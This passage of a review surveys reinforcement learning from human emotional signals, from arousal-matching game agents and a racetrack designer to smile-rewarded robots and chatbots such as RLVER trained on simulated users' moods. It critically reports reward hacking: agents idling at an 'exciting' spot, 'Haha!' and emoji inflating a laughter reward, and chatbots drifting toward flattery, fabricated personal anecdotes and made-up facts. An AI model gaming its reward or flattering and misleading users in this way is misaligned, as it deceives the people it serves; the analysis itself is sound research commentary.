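Agents trained to match players' arousal scored highest when those players were experts. Barthet, Liapis and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans*, divided the 108 players into four groups by how they drove, and trained agents to match each group's average arousal. The agents scored 11.0 when matching the experts, 7.0 when matching the advanced players, 2.7 when matching the intermediate players and 4.3 when matching the beginners. An agent rewarded only for points reached 16 when it had two minutes to drive.

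Bad driving in the data can't fully explain these failures, since the beginners themselves averaged 14 points and the intermediate players about 16. But the intermediate players took 53 seconds for the first lap, compared with 42 for the experts. Barthet, Liapis and colleagues suggest that the experts' shorter race pushed the program to find efficient routes and kept it from getting stuck. The agent with the beginners' target found none of the possible states in the second lap.

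The four arousal traces also stayed fairly close to the middle of the scale on average, so an agent could earn a good reward for matching them without driving properly. When the researchers gave equal weight to matching the beginners' score over the course of the race, the agent's final score rose from 4.3 to 14.3. Matching people's arousal seems to produce competent play only when those people play well and their arousal depends closely on playing well.

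### Finding one exciting place and staying there

Go-Blend explores well because it keeps an archive. *Affectively Framework* (Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues, 2024) used a more conventional algorithm. The framework is a software package that connects three AGAIN games to models of human arousal, so that other researchers can train agents on them. The games are *Pirates*, a platform game in the style of *Super Mario Bros.*; *Heist*, a shooting game; and *Solid Rally*.

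The reward in this framework depends on changes in arousal rather than its level. Every three seconds, the model finds the five most similar transitions in human play and outputs a number from 0 (arousal fell in all five) to 1 (it rose in all five). The researchers trained agents with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

The agents that maximised arousal scored zero in all 30 test runs of each of the three games. They quickly found a place near the start that the model rated as exciting and stayed there. Their average arousal reward was 0.86 in *Pirates* and 0.85 in *Heist*, compared with about 0.50 for human players in both games.

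A reward of 0.86 implies that the player's excitement keeps rising for almost the whole game. Someone who spent two minutes near the start of *Pirates* would presumably get bored, but the model compares each three-second window only with the one before, so it cannot detect boredom that builds up slowly. The agents were exploiting this limitation of the model. In the Go-Blend racing study, by contrast, the agent drove into situations that players may really have found arousing.

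Adding a task reward did not reliably help. With the two rewards weighted equally, the *Pirates* agent at first explored further into the level, then settled near the start and scored zero. In *Solid Rally*, the agent trained on the mixed reward reached 65% of the maximum score, against 41% for the agent trained on the task reward alone, but it earned slightly less arousal reward than an agent acting at random. The researchers trained only one agent for each combination of game and reward, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also point out that the arousal reward arrives only once every three seconds, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which action earned it.

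### An agent that designs racetracks

All the agents so far play games. The agent in *Closing the Affective Loop* instead builds racetracks for people to play, so it is the only one designed to evoke feelings in others. Its method, experience-driven reinforcement learning, comes from an earlier program that built *Super Mario Bros.* levels to satisfy a formula for fun. Barthet and colleagues replaced the formula with arousal data from *Solid Rally*.

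The agent puts together up to ten pieces of track, choosing from straights, bends, bridges and loops. A standard shortest-path algorithm then joins the two ends with plain pieces to make a circuit. A computer-driven car drives three laps, and every three seconds the arousal model predicts whether a player's arousal would have risen or fallen. The agent archives the designs that best match its target, as Go-Blend does with routes, and continues building from them.

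The three targets were arousal that rises throughout the race, arousal that falls throughout, and arousal that rises for the first third, falls for the second and rises again in the last. Accuracy is the percentage of predictions that go in the same direction as the target. The figures in brackets are for tracks made of random pieces.

| Player type | Raise arousal | Lower arousal | Vary arousal |
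|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 87.7% (72.4%) | 81.6% (66.4%) | 74.7% (57.1%) |
| Beginners | 78.8% (58.0%) | 96.2% (76.9%) | 87.5% (72.3%) |
| Excited experts | 75.9% (50.7%) | 98.1% (89.2%) | 75.3% (56.9%) |
| Unexcited experts | 97.4% (89.8%) | 53.4% (35.8%) | 72.7% (63.5%) |

The agent's tracks beat the random tracks in every case. They also did at least as well as those of a genetic algorithm, which makes new tracks from the best earlier ones, and were clearly better in four of the twelve comparisons. The hardest task was lowering the arousal of unexcited experts, where the agent did little better than chance.

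The results for the two expert groups are odd. The model predicts that excited experts, whose reported arousal climbed throughout the race, are easy to calm and hard to excite. It predicts the reverse for unexcited experts, whose arousal jumped at the start and then fell. Barthet and colleagues think this is partly because the test car drives about as well as a beginner and so can't show how an expert would experience a track.

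Their labelling may also have contributed. Because they dropped small changes, a slow climb or decline could disappear from the data while sudden changes in the other direction remained. For the unexcited experts, the data would then keep the initial jump but lose much of the decline that followed. If so, some of the high accuracies in the table reflect the labelling rule more than the players.

Tracks that raised arousal had more bridges and loops than tracks that lowered it (an average of 5.1 against 3.8) and fewer plain pieces. Barthet and colleagues note that bridges and loops make the car more likely to crash or leave the road, which can raise predicted arousal. The designer may therefore have learned the same link between mistakes and arousal as the agent that drove on the grass, though here the player would make the mistakes.

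No people drove these tracks in the study. The study used the same arousal model to guide the design and evaluate the result, so an accuracy of 98% means only that the model's predictions matched the target, and players might feel differently. The model was also trained on a single track layout. Its training data had no examples of how people react to two loops in a row, or to a bridge straight after a sharp bend, unless those happened to occur on that track. Barthet and colleagues acknowledge that human tests are still needed. Unlike a human player, the computer-driven car accelerates constantly and ignores the other cars.

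### Tests with human players

Few adaptive games tested with people aim to evoke a particular feeling. In *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation*, a review revised in June 2026, Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca (2025) found 23 studies from 2015 to 2025 in which a game sensed something about its players, modelled their experience, changed in response, and was tested with people. Most of these games adjusted difficulty or tried to improve engagement, performance or rehabilitation. For example, a game might measure stress to set a suitable level of challenge.

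The reviewers call this affect-informed adaptation and reserve "affective adaptation" for games that aim at the emotion itself. Few games aimed at stress, anxiety or horror, even though the reviewers had searched for those words. Hand-written rules were more common than machine learning. The search covered only papers that mentioned procedural content generation, the automatic creation of game content, so it probably missed some adaptive games. The review also excluded work tested only in simulation, such as the racetrack designer.

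*All Stories Are One Story* (2025) tests whether players notice an intended emotional pattern. Its level generator, which does not use reinforcement learning, turns a story's emotional arc into a series of dungeon rooms. Players rated games with and without such arcs, gave interviews and tried to identify the arc. A similar test could show whether drivers feel the rises and falls that the racetrack designer is supposed to produce.

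Reinforcement learning is also moving into games that adapt during play. *LLM-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Affective Game Adaptation* (Moghaddam, Santilli and Alipour) combines Q-learning with a language model. The language model can suggest one change to the game from a fixed menu, and Q-learning updates the value of each change based on its results. The menu limits what the system can do to a player, but a reward for arousal could still favour the most frustrating change on it.

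Adapting a game to players' emotions may not help every player. *Reading the Mind at Play* used recordings of players' brain activity to compare engagement with and without an emotion-adaptive game AI, and found no significant difference overall. Advanced players were more engaged with the adaptive version, while novices and intermediate players were highly engaged either way. The result for advanced players could be due to chance, because the experiment compared several subgroups, including by gender. The experiment measured engagement, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the game evoked a particular emotion.

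## What have machines learned from people's faces and laughter?

The racing agents' rewards came from excitement that players had reported long before. A camera or microphone can instead capture how someone reacts to what a machine has just done, but such feedback is scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) note that long training sessions tire people and wear out robots, that people give less feedback as training goes on, and that they reward more readily than they punish. Experimenters therefore usually have hundreds or thousands of reactions rather than millions.

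### A drawing program and its viewers' smiles

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, tried to improve a drawing program by filming people while they looked at its drawings. The program, Sketch RNN, is a neural network that draws animals, vehicles and common objects stroke by stroke. Each drawing starts from 128 random numbers, which determine roughly what it will look like.

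Jaques and colleagues first had to find out which expressions meant that someone liked a drawing. In a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches, better ratings went with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55). Worse ratings went with sadness (−0.41) and with the frown of concentration (−0.58). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches through webcams, compared each expression with that person's average face, and trained two networks on the results:

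1. **A value predictor** takes the code for a drawing and predicts the expressions the drawing will evoke.
2. **A generator** takes a random code and alters it so that the predictor expects more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration.

The value predictor is a kind of affect model, and the generator changes a code to raise the predictor's output, just as an agent acts to raise its reward. But this is not strictly reinforcement learning, because the generator makes a single change to one code instead of taking a sequence of actions, and it never receives people's reactions to its own drawings. Jaques and colleagues hoped that such feedback would also make AI safer, and they mention reinforcement learning only as a next step.

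Two double-blind tests compared the new drawings with the original program's. In the first, 76 people looked at 536 sketches, and the new ones evoked significantly more amusement and less sadness. In the second, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the new drawing about 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). The second test is more convincing because it didn't rely on the face-reading software that had guided the training.

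The cats now had whiskers and larger, smiling faces. The rhinoceroses were recognizable, whereas the original program had often drawn little more than a scribble. Viewers may have been smiling back at the cats, but that would not explain why the rhinoceroses improved.

Jaques and colleagues also report several faults in the signal. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own face in the webcam window, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. Expressions also drifted as people saw more sketches. They looked sadder (a correlation of 0.25) and seemed to concentrate less (−0.16). This drift does limited harm in a fixed batch of sketches if good and bad ones are spread evenly through the session. It could do more harm to an agent that learns during the session, because viewers' expressions would have drifted most by the time they saw its latest drawings.

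In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) later applied the idea to AI-generated images. They found that several facial movements correlated strongly with people's opinions of the images. Existing programs that predict those opinions from the image and the text prompt became more accurate when the researchers added a score based on the viewer's face.

### Four robots and their rewards

Other researchers have used people's reactions to reward robots that do learn by reinforcement, or are meant to. Four examples show how much the designs vary.

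| Robot | State | Actions | Reward | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish tutor, 2016 | The child's mood, engagement, use of the tablet and last answer (24 states) | Six emotional displays, or nothing | 0.4 × valence + 0.6 × engagement | 34 children, 18 of them in the analysis |
| Joke-teller, 2018 | Probability that the listener is smiling, and is laughing | Three types of joke, grimaces, sounds, and combinations | Half smiles, half laughter | 24 students |
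| Storyteller, 2019 | How the child answered a question, and how animated the face was (20 states) | Six kinds of sentence, by vocabulary and grammar | Half engagement, half language learning | 67 children |
| Checkers player, 2025 | Who is winning, the player's expression, and whether the player is aroused (18 states) | Three facial displays, each with easier, harder or unchanged play | One third game score, two thirds emotion score | 5 players |

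### Did happier children learn more?

Gordon and colleagues programmed their robot Spanish tutor to start by mirroring the child's mood. For nine of the 18 children analyzed, the robot kept this policy. For the other nine, it adapted over up to seven sessions. Between the first and last session, valence fell by 18 points with the fixed robot and rose by 7 with the adaptive one. Each figure has a standard error of 6, so the rise could easily be chance, but the fall probably was not. The adaptive robot seems to have kept the children from losing interest rather than made them happier than at the start. A comparison of the last session alone found no significant difference between the groups.

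Engagement made up 60% of the reward, but the robot had little influence on it. Of the gestures and sounds that Gordon and colleagues tested, only a long yawn changed engagement, and the change was a decrease. Oddly, the yawn also raised valence. Much of the reward may therefore have varied regardless of what the robot did, which would help explain why the policies were still changing after seven sessions. The robot also never met a child in a lasting bad mood, so it couldn't learn how to respond to one.

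The children learned some Spanish, mainly the words they had heard most often, such as those for "blue" and "monkey". But Gordon and colleagues did not report whether children with the adaptive robot learned more than the others, so the study can't show that better moods led to better learning.

The storytelling robot provides a better test. Park and colleagues gave 22 children a robot that adapted its choice of stories to each child, gave another 22 a robot with a fixed series of stories, and gave 23 no robot. They had added 25 unfamiliar words to some of the stories. After three months, the children heard each word and had to pick the right picture out of four. Children with the adaptive robot got 49% right (about 12 words), compared with 39% (about 10) for those with the fixed robot and 25% (about 6) for those with none, which is what guessing would achieve.

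Children with the adaptive robot also leaned forward more and had higher skin conductance, so engagement and learning improved together. But the difference in skin conductance was already there during the robot's opening small talk, which was the same for both groups, so it may reflect anticipation, or that group may have happened to include children who sweat more.

The experiment also can't show how much the children's faces contributed. Half of the reward measured language directly, and choosing stories at the right level for each child might improve a robot's teaching even without a camera. A comparison with a robot rewarded only for learning would have settled this. The policies were also trained on little data. Each child supplied about 420 learning steps for 120 combinations of state and action, an average of fewer than four per combination.

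### Laughter as the reward

Comedy is a simpler case, because making people laugh is almost the whole aim. In 2011, Heather Knight put a small humanoid robot on stage to tell jokes that people had written. It chose each joke based on how the audience had responded to earlier ones. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of live comedy with language models and robots, suggests that audiences at such shows may have been responding partly to the novelty. The people who smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings had also been responding partly to novelty.

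In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) built a robot to entertain one person at a time. It had 108 jokes, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds. It tried each category once, then usually repeated whichever had worked best for that listener's current mood, but chose at random 10% of the time. The reward was the average of the smile and laughter scores from the punchline to the end of the action. Each of the 24 students had one session with this robot and one with a robot that always chose at random, with the order balanced across students. Each session had 25 actions and lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

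Over both sessions, the learning robot's average reward was only 1.2 percentage points higher than the random robot's, with a standard error of 1.6. Weber and colleagues conclude that learning made no overall difference. The paper gives a p-value of .022 for this comparison, but that looks like a misprint. In the first sessions alone, the 12 students who met the learning robot were more amused than the 12 who met the random one (p = .02).

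Weber and colleagues attribute this pattern to first impressions. The students who started with the learning robot stayed more amused in the second session, when their robot chose at random, and the other students stayed less amused even with the learning robot. But the same pattern would appear if the first group happened to include more people who laugh easily. Comparing each student's reactions to the two robots avoids this problem, and that comparison found no difference.

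The students' stated preferences didn't favour the learning robot either. Asked which robot they liked better, 54% chose the one they had met last, 25% chose the first, and the rest couldn't say. On some questions they rated the random robot funnier. Weber and colleagues think this was because it varied its act more. The learning robot was much more likely to use one category seven or more times in a session (88% against 17%). A joke is less funny among similar ones, but a robot whose only input is the listener's current smile and laughter has no record of what it told before.

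Another problem was that some listeners laughed only after the next action had begun, so the robot credited their laughter to the wrong joke. Weber and colleagues expect later trials to correct such errors, though 25 actions offer few chances to do so.

### Laughter from a simulated audience

A language model playing the audience can provide far more reactions than 24 students. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) used one to train another language model to be good-humoured in everyday conversations, such as sorting out a supply closet with a colleague who teases and complains. After each reply, the audience model continued the conversation as the other participant. The reward increased with the probability that this continuation would begin with laughter. Other parts of the reward favoured staying on topic and avoiding repetition.

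Larson then looked for ways to cheat the reward. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply typically multiplied the predicted probability of laughter several hundred times. Laughter from the other speaker also raised the score for the next reply, regardless of its content. Larson therefore deleted laughter from both speakers' words before passing them to the audience model. This removed the advantage of "Haha!", "lol" and similar additions, but three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still worked. Larson found these loopholes by testing the reward directly, and the trained model rarely used the ones that remained.

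Larson's earlier idea was to reward surprise. A reply would pass if it differed from an ordinary continuation of the conversation but fitted one with a twist. In a test, 12 of 50 witty replies passed, but so did 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled at random. Adding a check for fluent language screened out the shuffled replies, but the combined test also rejected some of the witty ones, so Larson abandoned it.

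After the last of three training runs, the model's overall score in 1,000 test conversations rose from 0.65 to 0.74. The humour component rose by 0.009, short of Larson's preset target of 0.015, and two repeats of the test also fell short. Most of the overall gain came from a drop in the number of conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110. A reply could cause a zero just by containing stray Chinese characters or text between asterisks. The model's replies had become tidier and perhaps slightly funnier, but no human judged the jokes.

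### A checkers robot trained on five people

*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* combines a reaction with a game. The robot moves real checkers pieces while one camera watches the player's face and a wristband records bursts of skin conductance. Its reward is

r = (game score + 2 × emotion score) / 3

The game score is +1 when the player is losing and −1 when the player is winning, to keep the game challenging. The emotion score is +1 for a happy face or −1 for an angry one, multiplied by 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of skin-conductance bursts, which indicates how strong the feeling is.

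With one burst, the multiplier is 0.63. The robot then receives a reward of (1 + 1.26) / 3 = 0.75 if the player is happy and losing, 0.09 if the player is happy and winning, and −0.09 if the player is angry and losing. A single burst is enough for the emotion to outweigh the game, and the reward is highest when the player is happy and losing. A calm smile with no bursts adds nothing, so the robot gets no more reward from a contented player than from an expressionless one.

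To spare people a robot's early mistakes, the researchers used offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a log of past interactions. Five people played for about 36 minutes each against a robot that chose its displays and difficulty changes at random. These games produced 232 steps, which covered 63% of the possible combinations of state and action.

The researchers trained six algorithms on this log and compared each one's estimate of total future reward with the random robot's average of −1.36. Most estimates were too high. The best algorithm in its best configuration came within 0.23 of that average. But a policy that had learned to play better than the random robot should earn more than −1.36, so a close match suggests that the estimates were cautious, not that the policy was good. The researchers did not test a trained policy on people, so it remains unknown whether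 players would enjoy the games more or become better at checkers.

### Recent trials with the public

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tested how the choice of reward changes how a robot talks to strangers. For 12 days, a 28-centimetre-tall robot gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. It had six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with short or detailed answers. At the start of each encounter, a bandit algorithm chose the style. Bandit algorithms are a simple form of reinforcement learning that ignores states and tracks only how often each option has succeeded.

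The robot had 480 encounters under each of three rewards. Under the first, an encounter was a success if the visitor rated the conversation at least 6 out of 7. Under the second, the conversation had to end with thanks or a goodbye, and under the third, it had to have at least two exchanges. The robot learned different preferences among the six styles under each reward. The trials took place on two floors and at different times, so differences among the visitors may have contributed to this result.

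None of these rewards used facial expressions, and they needed a good deal of human work. Visitors had to enter a rating on a tablet, and three of the researchers watched the encounters by video and voted on whether each had met the other criteria. Face-reading software would take less work, but it can label mental effort as unhappiness. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), participants smiled at a robot about as often as at a human partner, with a smile at the start in 21 cases for the robot and 22 for the human. But the software often labelled people "sad" or "disgusted" when they were working out what a question meant or thinking of an answer.

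Jaques and colleagues had good reason to penalise concentration, because their pilot viewers frowned at drawings they disliked, but the same rule would be harmful in a tutor.

### Faces as evidence about a task

Some systems use people's facial reactions to learn a task rather than to make people happy. Cui and colleagues told people watching a simulated taxi only that the study was recording their reactions, and did not ask them to teach the taxi. They trained a network to predict the taxi's rewards from 17 people's faces, then tested it live with 10 new people. In the live test, the taxi started with no information about whether passengers, roadblocks or parked cars were good or bad. It assigned a probability to every ranking of the three, updated these probabilities from the observer's face, and drove according to the most likely ranking.

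The taxi earned more than a random policy with 9 of the 10 observers. With 7 of them, it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best possible driving. An observer's smile after the taxi picked up a passenger raised its estimate that passengers were worth collecting, but the smile had no value in itself. A laugh at a crash could still mislead the taxi, like the teacher's laugh at a dropped cup, but a better face reader could correct the error.

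Cui and colleagues also applied their network to a robot arm sorting rubbish. Fourteen people each watched the arm perform seven of eight preset motions. In each, the arm put a can, a different object or nothing into a recycling bin. The network, trained only on reactions to the taxi, scored how positive the faces looked during each motion. Averaged over all observers, its ranking of the motions agreed fairly well with the true one (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is a modest test, with only eight motions to rank, but it suggests that some reactions carry over from one task to another.

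*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) studied people who were deliberately teaching an agent. It used TAMER, a method in which a person praises or criticises an agent's actions and the agent learns to predict that feedback. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 pressed keys to train an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros.* while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the agent, but only the keypresses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in the museum.

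Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the keypresses from the faces. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who believed that their facial expressions mattered, because those visitors tended to exaggerate them. Competition between trainers improved accuracy further. This fits Hoque and Picard's finding that software recognizes acted expressions better than natural ones, so the results may not carry over to people who don't know that a machine is learning from them.

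Li and colleagues describe earlier systems that needed even more cooperation. One relied on nine stickers on the teacher's face, and another had a single, well-trained user.

Machines can also learn from reactions that aren't visible. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used signals from people's brains to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned much better than with an occasional task reward, and about as well as with a detailed reward written by hand. This comparison is possible because, unlike in robot comedy, success at the task doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

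Technology that interprets people's reactions can also be used to change those reactions. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could secretly record how people respond to advertisements or political messages and use the recordings to make the messages more persuasive.

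## How are chatbots trained on a user's emotions?

Robots that learn from people's faces rarely get more than a few thousand reactions. A chatbot can avoid this shortage by practising on a simulated user in thousands of conversations.

### From booking systems to comfort

The idea grew out of programs that help people book hotels and trains. According to Feng and colleagues, these programs used to be chains of separately trained parts. One part worked out what the customer had said, another chose what to do next, and a third put that choice into words. Only the second part learned by reinforcement learning, usually from a reward for completing the booking. By 2021, researchers were adding a reward for the customer's emotion. In 2024, a system called EmoLoop went further and trained its decision-making part in conversations with a simulated customer who wrote ordinary sentences.

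The gains were modest in Feng and colleagues' tests. EmoLoop had an average sentiment of 0.380, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a task success rate of 37.2%, compared with 0.346 and 35.2% for the same system without emotion. The reward could change what the program decided to do, but not the parts that read the customer's messages and wrote the replies.

A large language model does all of these jobs in one network, so a reward can change every word of a reply. In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this to train a chatbot whose only task was to make the user feel better. The work comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent.

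### One training conversation

RLVER takes its simulated user from SAGE, a test of chatbots' social skills. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), also at Tencent, introduced SAGE in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. Before each conversation, a language model invents a character with a name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking. It also writes a story about what is troubling the character, a hidden intention (what the character really wants from the conversation), and rules for which replies will raise or lower the character's mood. The chatbot sees none of this. Its instructions are to act as a friend and either improve the user's mood or become closer to the user.

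Each of the 500 training characters has one of eight hidden intentions, which are spread almost evenly. Half of the characters want emotional support: 66 want to hear that they are not at fault, 64 want deep empathy, 63 want a listener, and 57 want praise for what they did. The other half want help with thinking: 66 want to reflect on their own part in events, 66 want a critical analysis of the problem, 60 want to understand why other people acted as they did, and 58 want useful advice.

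In an example that Wang and colleagues print, the user has proposed an idea at work and nobody liked it. The hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel supported. Each turn of the conversation goes as follows:

1. The chatbot reads the conversation so far, writes some private reasoning, and then writes its reply.
2. The simulator answers a fixed series of questions about the reply, such as what it was trying to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it.
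3. The simulator picks a number from −10 to 10 and adds it to the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100.
4. The simulator writes the user's next message in a tone that suits the new score.

The boss had told the user that the idea lacked depth. The chatbot replies that speaking up took courage and honesty, and calls it leadership. It never asks what the idea was. This response is a good way to earn a reward given the user's hidden intention, but it would be poor help if the boss was right.

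Suppose the score starts at 50 and four replies change it by +6, +8, −2 and +9, so the conversation ends at 71. Wang and colleagues divide the final score by 100, which makes the reward for the whole conversation 0.71. A conversation stops early if the score reaches 100, at which point the user says thank you and goodbye, or if it falls so low that the user leaves. Otherwise it stops after eight or ten turns (the paper gives both figures).

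The simulator's instructions define the emotion score as a combination of the character's feelings and participation in the conversation. A user who is enjoying the chat can therefore have a high score while still feeling as bad as before about the original problem.

### How the reward changes the chatbot

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and picking one. Reinforcement learning makes words more likely if they led to a better reward than expected, and less likely if they led to a worse one. The advantage, A, is the actual reward minus the expected reward. Wang and colleagues compared two algorithms that differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

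Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also trained the game agents that settled in one exciting spot, uses a second network to predict the reward. If the network predicted 0.60 and the conversation earned 0.71, the advantage is 0.11, and the words in the chatbot's replies become a little more likely. PPO also limits the size of each change. For each word, it divides the new probability by the old one to get a ratio, ρ, and tries to maximise

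min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the algorithm gains nothing by raising the word's probability more than 20% in one update. A single lucky conversation therefore can't transform the chatbot.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no second network to predict the reward. It runs several conversations with the same user from the same starting point, four in RLVER's case, and compares each one's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

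A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the four conversations receive rewards of 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the advantages are about +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. The chatbot learns to write more like it did in the first conversation and less like it did in the last two. It learns nothing from the second, even if that user started at 40 and ended at 60, because the result was average for that user.

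### From 13.3 to 79.2

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on casual chat, which it had not been trained on, and on the Sentient Benchmark, which consists of 100 new SAGE conversations with people seeking support. Some versions wrote private reasoning before each reply.

| Training | Average final score | Reached 100 | Ended below 10 | Score in casual chat |
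|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, which scored 82.4, but in casual chat it remained well behind Gemini's 83.3. The training did little harm to other skills. The best version's score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and its instruction-following score fell from 70.4 to 68.6, while its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

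To see how the chatbot's style had changed, Wang and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to label the strategies in each reply. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common. In the best version, the measure for deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. But the average effect of the best version's advice on the emotion score rose from −4.0 to above zero, which suggests that it had learned when advice was welcome.

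Wang and colleagues see this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But half of the training characters wanted reflection, analysis or advice, so a chatbot that understood them should have offered these often. It may not have needed to, because Wang and colleagues note that the simulator can respond well to general encouragement even when a reply doesn't address what the character wants.

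The label "deep empathy" also covers replies in which the supporter agrees with the user's view or tells a story from the supporter's own life. In one example from the labelling instructions, the supporter recalls crying under a quilt in the last year of high school, which a language model could not have done. In another printed conversation, a trained version suggests that it and the user "grab a bite later", and the simulated user doesn't object. The chatbot was instructed to play a friend, so some pretence was to be expected. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a comforting statement is true. Some later designs address this by also rewarding factual reliability.

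Wang and colleagues also built a harsher simulator, whose characters revealed less and responded well only to replies that addressed their hidden intention. It accepted 33% of a standard set of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the ordinary simulator. Training with the harsher simulator produced a worse chatbot. With PPO and private reasoning, the chatbot trained with harsh users scored 66.4 on the ordinary benchmark, compared with 79.2 for the one trained with ordinary users. When tested with harsh users, they scored 44.7 and 59.6, respectively. Without private reasoning, the chatbot trained with harsh users scored 19.8 on the ordinary benchmark, barely above its starting point.

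This is probably because a chatbot that almost never pleases users early in training gets little information about what works. In the same experiment, the best chatbot's score dropped by about 20 points when the users became more demanding, so the headline result depends heavily on users who are easy to please.

### A repeatable score can still be wrong

Wang and colleagues call their reward verifiable and deterministic, and argue that this protects it from reward hacking. "Verifiable" is a term from mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code to see if it works. An emotion score has no correct answer to compare it with. A language model produces the score by following a written procedure, and "deterministic" means at most that the same conversation will always get the same score, which could still be consistently too high or too low.

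Unlike a reward network that outputs only a number, the simulator also writes down the character's thoughts, so a researcher can read why a reply raised the score and notice if the reason is bad. This helps only if someone reads the thoughts, because the training algorithm uses only the score.

As evidence against reward hacking, Wang and colleagues show that the chatbots did not earn higher scores just by writing longer replies. They also expected the variety of characters to make it harder to score well with a single trick. Both points are relevant, but a chatbot can also raise a simulated user's approval through manipulation or flattery, and flattery can be brief.

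Although the 100 test characters were new, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user's reactions in both training and testing, so the test could not have revealed a weakness in the simulator. If DeepSeek-V3 overvalues a certain kind of warm phrase, training would teach the chatbot to use that phrase, and the test would count it as an improvement in empathy.

### Checks on the simulated user

Wang and colleagues cite SAGE's own validation as evidence that the emotion score is psychologically sound. The strongest result there is a correlation of 0.82 between the score and DeepSeek-V3's answers to the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that measures how far people feel that a counsellor understands and accepts them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 fill it in after reading the simulated user's inner thoughts, which DeepSeek-V3 had also written. DeepSeek-V3 also produced the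 ratings of conversation quality that had a correlation of 0.79 with the score, so both figures show that the model is consistent with itself.

In a smaller check, four people looked at 100 points in conversations, along with the character's background, and said whether the user's emotion score should rise or fall. On average, their answers matched the simulator's 85.3% of the time and one another's 78.5% of the time. They judged the simulator's account of the character's feelings to be reasonable in 89.5% of cases.

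This is decent evidence that the score usually moves in a believable direction. It doesn't test the size of the changes, although the reward depends on their sum. The annotators were also guessing how an invented character would feel, not reporting their own feelings. And they judged ordinary conversations, whereas training pushes the chatbot toward whatever replies score highest, including unusual ones that the simulator may score wrongly.

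Zhang, Ma and colleagues also used other language models as the simulated user. The rankings of ten chatbots were similar, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The ranking therefore does not depend on the quirks of one model, but the models could all make the same mistakes in predicting what comforts people.

### Rewarding the best of several replies

RLVER rewards a chatbot according to the user's mood at the end of the conversation. Feng and colleagues instead reward their booking assistant according to how the emotion each reply evokes compares with those evoked by alternative replies. At each turn, the assistant writes several replies, and the simulated customer reacts to each with an emotion scored +1, 0 or −1. A reply's "emotion advantage" is its score minus the average score of the alternatives, divided by their standard deviation. The conversation then continues from one of the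 replies, chosen at random.

Suppose a customer is furious about a lost booking, and four possible replies score 0, −1, −1 and −1. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.7 for the reply that merely calmed the customer and −0.6 for each of the others. With a cheerful customer, all four replies might score +1, and the assistant would learn nothing because the scores don't differ. The assistant therefore gets credit for handling difficult customers well, but not for happening to meet pleasant ones.

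GRPO makes the same sort of comparison between whole conversations. The emotion advantage compares single replies, which makes it much clearer which words deserve the credit. But it takes only the next message into account. A false assurance that a room is available will please a customer now and annoy them when they arrive. This may be one reason why, in Feng and colleagues' experiments, training on sentiment alone reduced task success. The share of facts that the assistant omitted or made up also rose, from 1.50% to 2.19%. Their full system separately estimates how each reply affects the chance of completing the task by the end of the conversation.

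### Separate scores for distress and relationship

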